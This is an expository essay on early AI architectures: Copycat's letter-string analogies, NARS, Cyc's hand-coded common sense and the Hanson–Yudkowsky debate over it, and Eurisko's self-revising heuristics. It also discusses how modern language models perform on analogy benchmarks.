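Mitchell and Hofstadter (1989), in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model*, compare the scan with the best strategy for a gambler whose slot machine has two arms with unknown payoffs. The gambler should keep trying both arms but shift quickly towards whichever has paid more so far. Mitchell and Hofstadter also call the scan optimal whenever there are too many paths to explore in the time available. The comparison does not prove this, because a slot machine's payoffs stay the same, while the promise of an idea in Copycat depends on what the program has already built.

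### What does *xyz* become?

If *abc* changes to *abd*, the obvious rule does not work for *xyz*, because *z* has no successor. Many people answer *xya*, as if the alphabet were a circle. Mitchell and Hofstadter deliberately excluded that answer, so that anyone solving the puzzle would have to look at it in a new way. They show one run of the program in detail:

1. The temperature starts at 100. Codelets try out bonds in both directions and bridges between the strings.
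2. The program builds a bridge between *c* and *z*, since each is the rightmost letter of its string, and the temperature falls to 76. The successor bonds it has found make "successor" more active, so codelets begin to read *xyz* from left to right too. The temperature is now 71.
3. The program forms the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" and matches *a* with *x*, *b* with *y* and *c* with *z*. Everything fits, and the temperature drops almost to zero.
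4. It tries to apply the rule and fails at *z*. The temperature jumps back to 100 and structures start to break up. Because *z* caused the failure, the concept of that letter becomes highly active. Activation spreads to "last in the alphabet" and from there to "first in the alphabet".
5. After several attempts that lead nowhere, codelets build a bridge between *a* and *z*, the first and last letters of the alphabet. The bridge also pairs "leftmost" with "rightmost".
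6. The program begins to read *xyz* from right to left, as a run of predecessors, and the temperature falls to 60 and then much lower. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is *wyz*.

The appeal of *wyz* is its symmetry. One string starts at *a* and goes up the alphabet, the other starts at *z* and goes down, and in each the letter furthest from the start moves one step further away. Unlike this run, most runs either never built the bridge between *a* and *z* or soon destroyed it. In 1989 the program more often answered *xyd*, by changing the last letter to *d*. It also gave *yyz*, which changes the leftmost letter but still moves it forward in the alphabet, and *xyz*, on the rule that every *c* becomes a *d*.

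### Copycat's answers and people's

Mitchell later ran Copycat a thousand times on each of several puzzles. Burns and Schreiner (1992), in *Analogy and Representation*, compared her results for two of them with the answers of 140 students. In both puzzles, *abc* changes to *abd*. For *kji*, Copycat's main answers were *kjh*, *kjj* and *lji*, and two others came up only once each. Of the 66 students who did this puzzle first, 24 answered *kjh* and 14 answered *kjj*. For *mrrjjj*, Copycat's most common answers were *mrrkkk* and *mrrjjk*. Of the 74 students who did this puzzle first, 34 answered *mrrkkk* and 11 answered *mrrjjk*.

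When Burns and Schreiner left out the answers that Copycat cannot produce, they found no statistically significant difference between the program and the students. This is encouraging, but with so few students they could have missed a moderate difference. Leaving out those answers also removed the cases in which the program does worst. One such answer from the students was *mrrkkkk*, in which both the letter and the number of letters go up by one. Copycat cannot produce it because it cannot interpret the same group in two ways at once. Mitchell had earlier compared the program with 32 people on one puzzle and 10 on the other, and found clearly different answer frequencies.

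The order of the puzzles also affected people's answers. Only 14 of 66 students answered *kjj* when *kji* came first, but 43 of 74 did when *kji* came second. Of the 34 who first answered *mrrkkk*, 23 went on to answer *kjj*, while only two of the 14 who first answered *kjj* went on to answer *mrrkkk*. To explain this, Burns and Schreiner propose that a loose description of one puzzle is easier to carry over to the next than a detailed one. Copycat could not show this effect because it starts every run in the same state.

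### What Yudkowsky borrowed and changed

Yudkowsky, who thought AI researchers too quick to discard old ideas, treated Copycat as a source of reusable techniques in *Levels of Organization*.

He valued the terraced scan as a way to save computation, since ordinary computers couldn't do many things at once as the brain can. It would let an AI run a quick test on many concepts and a full test on only a few. The saving would matter far more to a general AI, which might have many thousands of concepts, than to Copycat, which had 60.

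He also used Copycat's correspondences to build a concept out of simpler parts. His example is the number five, which he constructs from two conditions called unique correspondence and complete mapping. Someone could use them to check whether a bowl holds five apples without counting:

1. Take a standard group of five, such as the fingers of one hand.
2. Pair each apple with a finger, never using the same apple or the same finger twice. This is unique correspondence.
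3. When the apples or the fingers run out, see whether anything is left over on either side. If nothing is, the mapping is complete and there are five apples.

Mathematicians use the same test to define when any two sets have the same number of members. Relaxing one condition produces a different concept. If only apples may be left over, the test is for "at least five", and if only fingers may be left over, it is for "at most five". If several apples may share a finger, as long as every finger has one, fifty apples pass the test as well as five. If any other group can replace the hand, the concept becomes "the same number as".

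A system can use a concept built in this way to examine a scene, which it cannot do with a token labeled "five". It could also use the concept in reverse, as Yudkowsky's design required, to picture five apples by adding them one at a time until no finger was left over.

Copycat cannot build such a concept. It has ready-made concepts for the numbers one, two and three, and Hofstadter and Mitchell say that the program creates no permanent new ones. Its concepts adapt to each puzzle, but the changes disappear afterwards. Yudkowsky wanted a system that would form concepts and keep them. His example shows how to get a new concept by changing one part of an old one, but the harder problem is to decide which changes are worth keeping, because a program could relax conditions indefinitely and fill its memory with useless concepts.

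In *Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, a set of notes from July 2001, Rising proposed letting Copycat's concepts form from incoming data instead of supplying them in advance. He identified the main flaw himself: nobody could predict what codelets the system would need for the new concepts. Copycat can look for successors, for example, only because a programmer wrote a codelet that detects them.

A seed AI would also have to understand its own reasoning, and Copycat kept no record of how it reached an answer. The *Metacat Home Page* describes a successor program in which Hofstadter's group later worked on this problem. Metacat solves the same kind of puzzle but also records what happens during a run, so it can recognise when it is stuck and compare answers.

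### Pei Wang and reasoning with too little knowledge

Hofstadter also influenced the other blueprint. Pei Wang studied with him at Indiana University, took a doctorate there in 1995, and became Webmind's first paid employee and its director of research. In Goertzel's account of the company's design, Wang defines intelligence as the ability to work and adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system in this sense has to meet five conditions at the same time:

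- It is finite, with limited computing power and storage.
- It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and all of them have deadlines.
- It can make guesses that go beyond what its knowledge proves, and later evidence can overturn them.
- It is open to any new knowledge that it can express, whatever the relation to what it already holds.
- It reorganizes its own memory in the light of experience, on the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

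Goertzel defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He thought any physical system with this ability would have to meet most of Wang's conditions anyway. The definitions differ in principle, because a machine with a stored answer for every possible situation would be intelligent by Goertzel's definition but not by Wang's. No real machine could store that many answers, so the difference matters little to an engineer.

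Wang's NARS, or Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, applies his definition to logic. A traditional logical system starts from axioms that it treats as certain, but in NARS any belief can change. Each belief has two numbers. Its frequency is the proportion of the evidence that supports it. Its confidence depends on how much evidence there is, and in the usual version of the system it is

confidence = *n* / (*n* + 1),

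where *n* is the amount of evidence. If nine out of ten swans have been white, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. After 100 swans, 90 of them white, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is 0.99, so a few more black swans will make less difference.

NARS uses the same numbers when it generalizes. Suppose its beliefs include that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety flies, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. It can conclude that birds fly, but with a confidence of only about 0.45, because this is a single example. A second flying bird raises the confidence to about 0.62. A penguin then lowers the frequency to 0.67 but raises the confidence to about 0.71, because a counterexample is also evidence.

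Because a system with limited time cannot draw every conclusion its beliefs allow, NARS picks what to work on at random, with higher-priority items more likely to be picked, much as Copycat picks codelets. Wang thus kept the idea behind the terraced scan and used it with a logic that applies to any subject. Unlike Copycat, NARS can also combine old concepts into new ones and keep them.

In the latest version of his overview of the field (February 2026), Wang groups NARS with projects that try to capture a general principle of intelligence rather than copy the brain or human behaviour. Such a system should be able to attempt any problem it can represent, with no guarantee of solving it. He reports the objections that this aim is vague and that the resulting systems do not behave like people. Both objections are reasonable, and the vagueness makes it hard to say how close NARS has come to achieving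 the aim. He also objects to equating general AI with language models, though language models can already do far more kinds of work than NARS.

### A general theory or a hand-built toy

In 1992 Hofstadter, David Chalmers and Robert French criticised other computer models of analogy, especially the Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, which implemented a theory by the psychologist Dedre Gentner. A programmer gives SME two descriptions, for example of the solar system and of an atom, and it looks for the best match between their structures. It might pair the sun with the nucleus because smaller things go round each of them. The three argued that the programmer had already done the difficult part by choosing the relevant facts and stating them in a convenient form. They thought people work out how to describe a situation while looking for the analogy. In the *xyz* run, for instance, "last in the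 alphabet" became relevant only after the first match had failed.

Gentner, Kenneth Forbus and their colleagues answered in 1998 that describing and matching can influence each other and still be separate processes, since a program can alternate between them. They considered "high-level perception", Hofstadter's name for the combined process, too vague to build a model from. They also questioned how much a program limited to letter strings could show about analogy in general, whereas SME used one matching procedure for many subjects.

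Mitchell had similar complaints about ACME, a program by Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard. She argued that it considered far too many possible matches, that its programmers tailored the descriptions to each problem, and that those descriptions had no real meaning for the program. *Competing Models of Analogy* (Burns and Holyoak, 1994) responded by testing ACME on Copycat's puzzles. ACME produced the most common human answers and some that Copycat could not. Holyoak was defending his own program, but the result shows that the puzzles can be solved without Copycat's architecture.

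Ichien and Liu (2023) write that the early advocates of high-level perception never built a model that put their theory into practice, and instead used hand-coded representations suited to toy problems. This is a little harsh, since Copycat does change its description of *xyz* during a run. But Hofstadter and Mitchell chose the 60 concepts and set their depths, giving high values to those they had seen matter in many problems. The program also receives letters already identified, so it never has to recognise an *a* on a page.

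Hofstadter's side was right that choosing a description is a large part of making an analogy. Copycat shows that a program can do some of this when people have supplied all the possible ingredients. It does not show where the ingredients come from, and a general AI would have to find most of them itself. The terraced scan could be useful to Yudkowsky even if Copycat was a poor theory of human analogy, because the scan is a way of dividing up a search and does not depend on letters.

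### Analogies in language models

Hofstadter and Mitchell argued in 1995 that slippage requires each concept to have an explicit core, so that there is something definite to slip from and to. They concluded that neural networks have no equivalent of this core if they spread each concept over many units. Language models are networks of this kind, but they solve many letter-string puzzles that require slippages. In 2023 researchers reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed students on a range of analogy problems, including letter strings.

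Critics suspected that the models had relied on familiar material, and tested them with alphabets in an unfamiliar order. Mitchell and a colleague reported in 2025 that people still did well on simple puzzles with changes like this, while GPT models did much worse. The difference was smaller on complex puzzles, where people did badly too. The original researchers replied that some of the altered puzzles required counting along a scrambled alphabet, which these models do poorly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it did about as well as people.

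Children make a useful comparison because they have had much less practice than adults. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models on letter-string puzzles. Some puzzles used the Latin alphabet, some the Greek alphabet and some a list of symbols in an arbitrary order. The children and adults transferred their skill with Latin letters to the other two sets, but the models did not do so reliably. All four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

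Models have improved quickly on ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019. In the original form, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The task is similar to Copycat's but has a much wider range of possible rules. On the second version, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, and its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026. The third version puts the solver in small interactive environments without instructions. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, Astra scored 100 per cent on it with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

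A solver can get the right answer without finding the intended rule. In *Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?* (2025), Mitchell and her colleagues asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the grids came as text, the best models were as accurate as people, but their rules more often relied on superficial patterns and less often expressed the intended idea. When the grids came as pictures, accuracy fell sharply, yet the models often stated a suitable rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning on text and understated it on pictures. Those models were a year older than Astra, so we can't assume that Astra takes the same shortcuts. Mitchell has stayed cautious, and the subtitle of her 2026 essay *Jagged Intelligence* refers to the "dangerous unknowns" in language models.

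Hofstadter changed his mind more sharply. In 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its words, after it gave serious answers to nonsensical questions. In an interview the following year, he said that the progress of such systems had shaken some of his deepest beliefs and that machines might soon far surpass humans. He had not expected such progress for a very long time.

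## Cyc and the case against hand-coded symbols

Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote Copycat's 60 concepts by hand. In 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to hand-code the concepts for all of everyday life. His project, Cyc (the name comes from "encyclopedia"), became the largest attempt to give a computer common sense by writing the knowledge down. Yudkowsky thought it was a clear example of how not to build a mind.

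### What nobody bothers to say

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts he wanted a computer to have. People have to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Even children's encyclopedias leave such things out, because a reader who needed to be told them could not follow the rest.

Lenat would have preferred a program that read books or learned from examples, but he thought that both methods needed the knowledge they were supposed to supply. To understand "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box", a reader has to know the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and playpens. When police arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but with "advocated" in place of "feared", it means the demonstrators. Learning has the same difficulty, because a learner builds on what it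 already knows. Lenat decided to write about a million statements by hand, enough for the system to start reading and learning for itself from the mid-1990s. He and Mary Shepherd began the work "knowing we had little chance of success".

Cyc's writers put each statement into formal logic. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how they would write "people love their children":

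(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, for any x and y, if x is a person and y's parent, then x loves y. The formula is useful because a program can combine it with others. Suppose the program is asked whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. A daughter is a child, so the parent loves her. People who see an event know who did what, and a first step is an important achievement. Learning that someone you love has achieved something important makes you happy, and happy people smile. The program assumes that the parent is not smiling, derives a contradiction from these rules, and answers yes. It can print every step as its explanation.

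Most of Cyc's rules are true only by default. Parents usually love their children, for example, but some do not. Lenat's team at first assigned each rule a numerical degree of certainty, but dropped the numbers because dozens of people were inventing them and nobody could justify them. Cyc instead collects arguments for and against an answer and prefers the more specific ones. This is sensible, but it hides how quickly doubt builds up in a long argument. If each of 100 steps independently held 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain would hold only about 37 per cent of the time. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, and they admit that long chains of usually true steps can go wrong.

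The team also divided the assertions into contexts, or microtheories, each with its own assumptions. The statement that you can usually see people's noses belongs to a context that assumes there is enough light. A separate context for total darkness can contain the statement that you see nothing, without conflicting with the first. Cyc can list several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and report that there are none in the real world. Contexts also save space, because a rule in the context for 2023 does not have to include the year.

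A program that searches for proofs in such a rich logic is extremely slow, so the team wrote special-purpose reasoners for common kinds of problem. One stores all the consequences of "is located in" beforehand, so it can find in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another applies the quadratic formula. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The team kept the general proof-finder as a last resort until they noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

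Lenat's figures for 1995 and those of Lenat and Marcus for 2023 show how the project grew:

| | 1995 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | about 100 person-years | about 2,000 person-years |
| Assertions written by hand | about 1 million | tens of millions |
| Named contexts | hundreds | about 10,000 |

### The renaming test

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky calls semantic networks "poisonous to AI research". By the late 1980s, Lenat had moved Cyc from a simple network of this kind to a richer logic, because labelled links could not easily express that Austin is *between* Dallas and San Antonio, or that one government *believes* something about another. But Yudkowsky's objection applies to both, since a name in a logical formula also gets its meaning only from other formulas.

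As a test, he proposes taking a store of knowledge that links the token "hamburger" to "food" and "chair" to "furniture", and replacing every name with a random code. Nobody could then tell, he says, whether G0025 used to mean hamburger or chair. The program would draw the same conclusions, with codes in place of names, so the English names had helped only the people reading them. A programmer who sees "hamburger" thinks of a hamburger and easily assumes that the program has the same idea.

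The claim is too strong for a very large store. If people eat G0025, and it consists of cooked G0311 between two halves of G0090, which bakers make, then G0025 can mean only a few things. With enough links, perhaps only one meaning would fit. But a person who worked this out would be using their own knowledge of food, which the program lacks. The test therefore shows that the tokens have no connection to the world, as Harnad had argued with his Chinese dictionary, but not that the links contain no information.

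### Addition by lookup table

Yudkowsky's second argument imagines researchers who want a machine to add but do not know how addition works. They decide to store every answer separately, with one entry for 2 + 2 = 4, another for 21 + 16 = 37, and so on. An ordinary processor of the time added numbers of 32 binary digits, or bits. Each number can take 2³² values, so the table needs

2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ = 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 entries,

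or about 18 billion billion.

The procedure, by contrast, is tiny. In each column, the processor adds two bits and the carry from the previous column. Each of these three is 0 or 1, so an eight-line table covers every case, and the processor applies it 32 times.

In Yudkowsky's satire, the researchers recruit volunteers over the internet to enter more sums, philosophers explain that the token "thirty-seven" has meaning because it refers to thirty-seven objects, and optimists blame earlier failures on slow computers. He thought that much of AI's "common-sense problem", the apparently endless list of facts that a reasoning program needs, came from the same mistake. People can read most of these facts off a mental picture instead of storing them.

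He admits that the comparison is partly unfair. It cannot prove that AI went wrong in the same way, and the imaginary researchers' table would contain real regularities, from which a Martian could work out that it described addition. He thought a semantic network left too little for a Martian to work from.

The comparison is also unfair to Lenat because he did not store every answer. It would take roughly a hundred million rules to state separately that no moose is a mouse, no mouse is an oak and so on for 10,000 kinds of living thing. Cyc's writers instead connected it to the standard biological classification and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc can answer trillions of trillions of questions whose answers nobody wrote down.

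Cyc was therefore closer to a book of general rules than to a table of sums. But its rules describe the results of how things behave in the world, and exceptions to them need more rules. For example, teachers mostly sit at work, but gym teachers do not, and a particular gym teacher might be an exception to that. Cyc needed far fewer entries than a lookup table, but its writers had no way to know when they had finished.

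### Opacity and isolation

Yudkowsky's other main charge, that programmers hand-coded what a system should learn, also applies to Cyc. He warned against confusing a microtheory of vision with vision itself. Cyc's statement about noses, for example, does not help a computer find a nose in a photograph.

He also thought a hand-written concept would be poorer than a learned one, even if its programmer understood all this. Someone who learns what a butterfly is keeps memories of particular butterflies and connects the idea to related ones, such as fluttering. No programmer would have the patience to write all of that. If an AI needed some ready-made concepts to get started, its makers should create them with the same tools the AI would use, and let it replace them as soon as possible.

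He named two further dangers. One, "opacity", is that the AI's own processes may be unable to change what a programmer has put in. Cyc's assertions were fairly open to such change, because its language allowed statements about other statements and Cyc could trace its reasoning through them. The complaint applies much more to its special-purpose reasoners. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they did it so quickly and then wrote another reasoner, so Cyc was given the method rather than learning it.

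"Isolation" means that a concept supplied ready-made may lack the related ideas that a learner would have picked up along the way. Lenat's team tried to supply these ideas in advance by reading ordinary text and asking what the writer had taken for granted. For example, if someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, although in "its roof" it would refer to the barn. The team would record that animals have heads and barns do not, then add that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it. Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might try to "second-guess isolation" by writing in many related facts, but he thought this was no substitute for learning.

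### The quarrel over Lenat's lesson

Before he began Cyc, Lenat had built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky greatly admired. Robin Hanson, the economist who argued with Yudkowsky in September 1998, thought this gave Lenat's later views some weight. According to Hanson, Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that researchers had already found most of the big ideas and that progress now depended on collecting huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge.

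Yudkowsky replied "Lenat's wrong" in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, the post of 10 September 1998 that also contains his list of borrowed ideas. He said that Cyc had failed all its major goals and was making little progress. He allowed that common-sense knowledge might be important, but said it could not take the form of a semantic network. He thought Lenat had succeeded with one big idea and then failed with many small ones.

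Goertzel gave a milder verdict in his April 2001 description of Webmind. He wrote that Cyc had started as an attempt at true AI and had produced "a somewhat useful knowledge database and a fairly ordinary inference engine", but he saw no sign of a programme to build a mind that could act and create for itself. This was a fair description of the work, though not of the project's ambition. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had written in 1993 that they were engineers building a shared store of information for other programs, but Lenat still expected Cyc to learn.

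Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the argument again on their blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* reprints the exchange (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky had remarked that Lenat built Eurisko "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson replied in a post called "I Heart Cyc". He argued that anyone who thought Lenat had made the best AI system ever should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, which was that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He said researchers kept starting from nothing when they should have been adding to a common store of knowledge, and he called Cyc's store "truly spectacular" in size and scope.

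Hanson did not think Cyc was close to human intelligence, since it held only a small fraction of common sense. He listed the usual complaints, including Cyc's logical form and the secrecy around it, but did not think any of Lenat's choices were obviously wrong. As a test, he suggested that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into whatever form they used.

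Yudkowsky replied with the renaming test. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play just as well if its programmers replaced the word "bishop" with a random code. Cyc might really understand the number four, he thought, but almost everything else in it was "fake knowledge". It also lacked most of what a mind needs, such as the ability to reason about probabilities, to sense and to act. He pointed out that people can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc.

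Hanson objected that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word they spoke or heard with a random code. He was right that the test is unfair to a program whose job is to answer questions in English. Chess suits the test unusually well because the program contains the rules, and they define everything about a bishop that matters to the game, whereas no comparable set of rules defines a hamburger.

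Computers already did many things that chimpanzees could not, and Hanson thought researchers should develop whichever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones. Answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be that ability. This was a reasonable defence of trying Cyc in 1984, but it was less convincing by 2008 because the stronger abilities were more than ten years late.

### Forty years of assertions

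In 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc was reaching the point at which it could support reading and automatic learning, and that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high". The project's own figures suggest that this never happened. The first million assertions took about 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. Liu's *Cyc*, a self-described obituary for the project, puts the later total at 30 million rules, which took 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. That is 15,000 rules per person-year, at nearly seven dollars a rule. The totals may not count exactly the same things, but if Cyc had learned to read, its output per person-year should have risen far more.

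Cyc did find practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that would take a doctor's request in ordinary English, find suitable patients for a study and explain its choices. In another project with the clinic, researchers had found statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, but many of the links were misleading. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, and the chain often implied something else the researchers could check in patients' records, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level.

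But Stephen Reed, who had worked at the company, recalled in 2008 that it lived mainly on government research contracts and had no other money for improving Cyc. Few outsiders adopted the system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may have been because it was closed. That would explain why other researchers ignored Cyc, but not why it failed to learn inside the company, where everyone had access to it.

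Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after he and Marcus finished their paper. In it they write that Cyc's knowledge is often too narrow, its English is worse than ChatGPT's, and its answers are sometimes too slow. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, and treats how to encode it as a separate question. In 2025 thirty-two researchers argued for a new general store of knowledge, and Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, compare its goal to Cyc's.

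### Common sense from text

Lenat had said in 1995 that counting which words occur together could not determine what "pen" means in "The box is in the pen", or whom "they" refers to in the sentences about the police. He was right about the statistical methods of the time. Language models also learn from patterns in text, but in a far richer way, and they now handle such sentences routinely.

In 2023 Lenat and Marcus could still find simple questions that ChatGPT got wrong. It told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave the wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. They argued that a model trained on text would miss such facts because nobody writes them down. Later models answer questions like these easily, even though people still seldom write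 such facts down.

This is probably because writers rely on common sense they do not state. A system that has to predict the next word in a story about a horse and a barn will do better if it has learned that barns have roofs and no heads. Lenat's team looked for this kind of unstated knowledge one sentence at a time, while training does so across billions of sentences without anyone having to spell out the missing facts.

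Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Nobody got a general AI by writing down common sense, and the method that worked lets a system form its own concepts, each connected to a great many others. Those concepts avoid isolation for roughly the reason he gave.

But his renaming test also looks weaker now. A language model receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number, so it starts with something like G0025 rather than an English name. If engineers shuffled the numbers before training, the model would learn just as well. It learns enough from how the numbers occur together to talk sensibly about hamburgers and chairs. Many people would still deny that a model trained only on text knows what a hamburger is, but the relations between symbols hold much more information than Yudkowsky supposed, if there are enough relations and a system can learn from them.

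Lenat and Hanson were right that an AI needs an enormous amount of knowledge and that most of it would come from people. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that scores the two men's predictions, judges that Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. On the importance of human knowledge, it leans slightly towards Hanson but finds the predictions too vague to settle. It notes that Google's PaLM 2 paper credits 18 people with work on the data, more than it credits with work on the architecture.

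Yudkowsky's best counter-example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became better at Go than any person without studying any human games. He took it as evidence that a well-designed system can do without what people have learned. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for this in narrow tools. Go has fixed rules, so a program can learn what works by playing itself millions of times. A program can't practice everyday life this way, and language models were first trained on human writing.

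Hanson's own test counts against him, however. He had expected serious projects to import Cyc's knowledge, and thought that machines would be able to use its tidy assertions well before they could use ordinary prose, but machines that could use prose came first. In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate an English question into Cyc's language. Its output looked nearly right, except that it had a date, rather than a person, touching the blue object. They thought that correcting such attempts might be easier than teaching Cyc to read English by itself.

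## Eurisko, the program that revised its own heuristics

Before he began Cyc, Lenat wrote two programs meant to make discoveries by themselves. AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis. Its successor, Eurisko (Greek for "I discover"), could also invent and change heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its work. Yudkowsky knew of no other program so close to his idea of a seed AI, so it mattered to him how much Eurisko had done by itself and why it stopped improving.

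### From sets to prime numbers

AM started with about 100 concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, according to *Generative Logic* (2025), a paper on a more recent discovery program. None of the concepts was a number. Some heuristics proposed new concepts or looked for examples of existing ones. Others rated how interesting a concept was, for instance by counting its examples or its links to concepts already rated highly, as *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) explains. AM used the ratings to choose what to explore next.

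Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, describes how AM reached its most famous results. He had rebuilt part of AM and Eurisko at MIT.

1. AM had a test for whether two lists are equal. It loosened this into a test for whether two lists are the same size.
2. A heuristic called Canonize looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal. It replaced every element with the letter T, so any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "numbers".
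3. By restricting operations on lists to these new lists, AM got addition and multiplication.
4. Some numbers, but not most, have exactly two divisors. AM made them into a separate concept, the primes.
5. AM restricted addition to primes and examined the sums. It conjectured that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as Christian Goldbach had in 1742.

AM proved none of this, because Lenat had not designed it to write proofs. He also supplied part of the meaning, since AM produced only lists of Ts, which he recognised as numbers. AM went on to define many more concepts, but fewer and fewer of them were useful.

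### Units, worth and agendas

Lenat first thought that AM had run out of suitable heuristics, because it had moved from set theory into number theory but was still using the rules he had written for set theory. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982), he calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", so a new field needs new ones. The obvious solution was to let the program study heuristics as it had studied sets. According to *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), it took him about six years to make this work.

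Eurisko stores each concept as a "unit", a data structure with named slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, has a slot listing the categories it belongs to and others pointing to units for its range and damage. It also has two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The first, called Worth, measures how useful energy guns are on a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 after many simulated battles showed that enough armour would stop their fire. The second measures how useful the unit has been to Eurisko's research. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program compared energy guns with other weapons and learned little.

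Heuristics are units too, with slots for their conditions and actions. A heuristic that modifies concepts can therefore modify other heuristics, or itself, so Lenat did not need separate rules for changing rules.

Eurisko chooses a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic has its own agenda of tasks, and each task has a rating and a list of reasons for doing it. Eurisko takes the highest-rated task, but moves on to the next if the reasons for it have become too weak. Otherwise it collects the heuristics attached to the task's concept or to more general concepts, runs the relevant ones, and records how long they took and what they produced. If a task fails, Eurisko usually puts it back on the agenda along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

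### One heuristic, revised

Lenat describes how Eurisko revised a heuristic called H12. Eurisko had used H12 many times, and another heuristic was to try generalising any operator with a long record of success. Eurisko therefore added "generalise H12" to an agenda.

When Eurisko reached the task, one heuristic examined H12's preliminary test. Each heuristic has a quick test like this so that the program can skip a slower check when the heuristic is obviously irrelevant. H12's test joined its conditions with AND. Eurisko made a copy of H12, called H12′, and changed the AND to OR in the copy. To use an invented example, a heuristic that looked only at functions that were slow *and* often used would now look at any function that was slow *or* often used.

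H12′ passed the preliminary test much more often but the slower check no more often, so the change had gained nothing. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a condition, another prohibited generalising a preliminary test, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. These were sweeping conclusions from one failure, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The first and a version of the second became permanent.

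Eurisko had changed one of its own rules, measured the effect and learned something about how to make such changes. But the improvement was small, because H12 itself was no better than before.

### From sixty lines of code to three

In the early attempts, Lenat gave each heuristic only two main slots, IF and THEN, each containing a block of Lisp code that was often more than a page long. When the program altered these blocks, the new heuristics were nearly always useless or worse. Lenat compares a large program to thousands of pieces in an unstable balance, which almost any random push will upset.

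He then understood that AM had done so well because its definitions were short and Lisp is close to mathematics. For example, AM's definition of a set of sets says that *s* is a set and that every element of *s* is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. But AM built new definitions out of old ones, and as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its changes to them worked less often.

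Lenat solved this by dividing the heuristics into small pieces with known purposes. Many of them, for instance, printed a message just before they finished, so he moved those commands into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint. He did the same with other common tests and actions until the IF and THEN slots were gone. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. A slot for defining new concepts now held only commands that define concepts, so a small change to one command usually produced another that worked.

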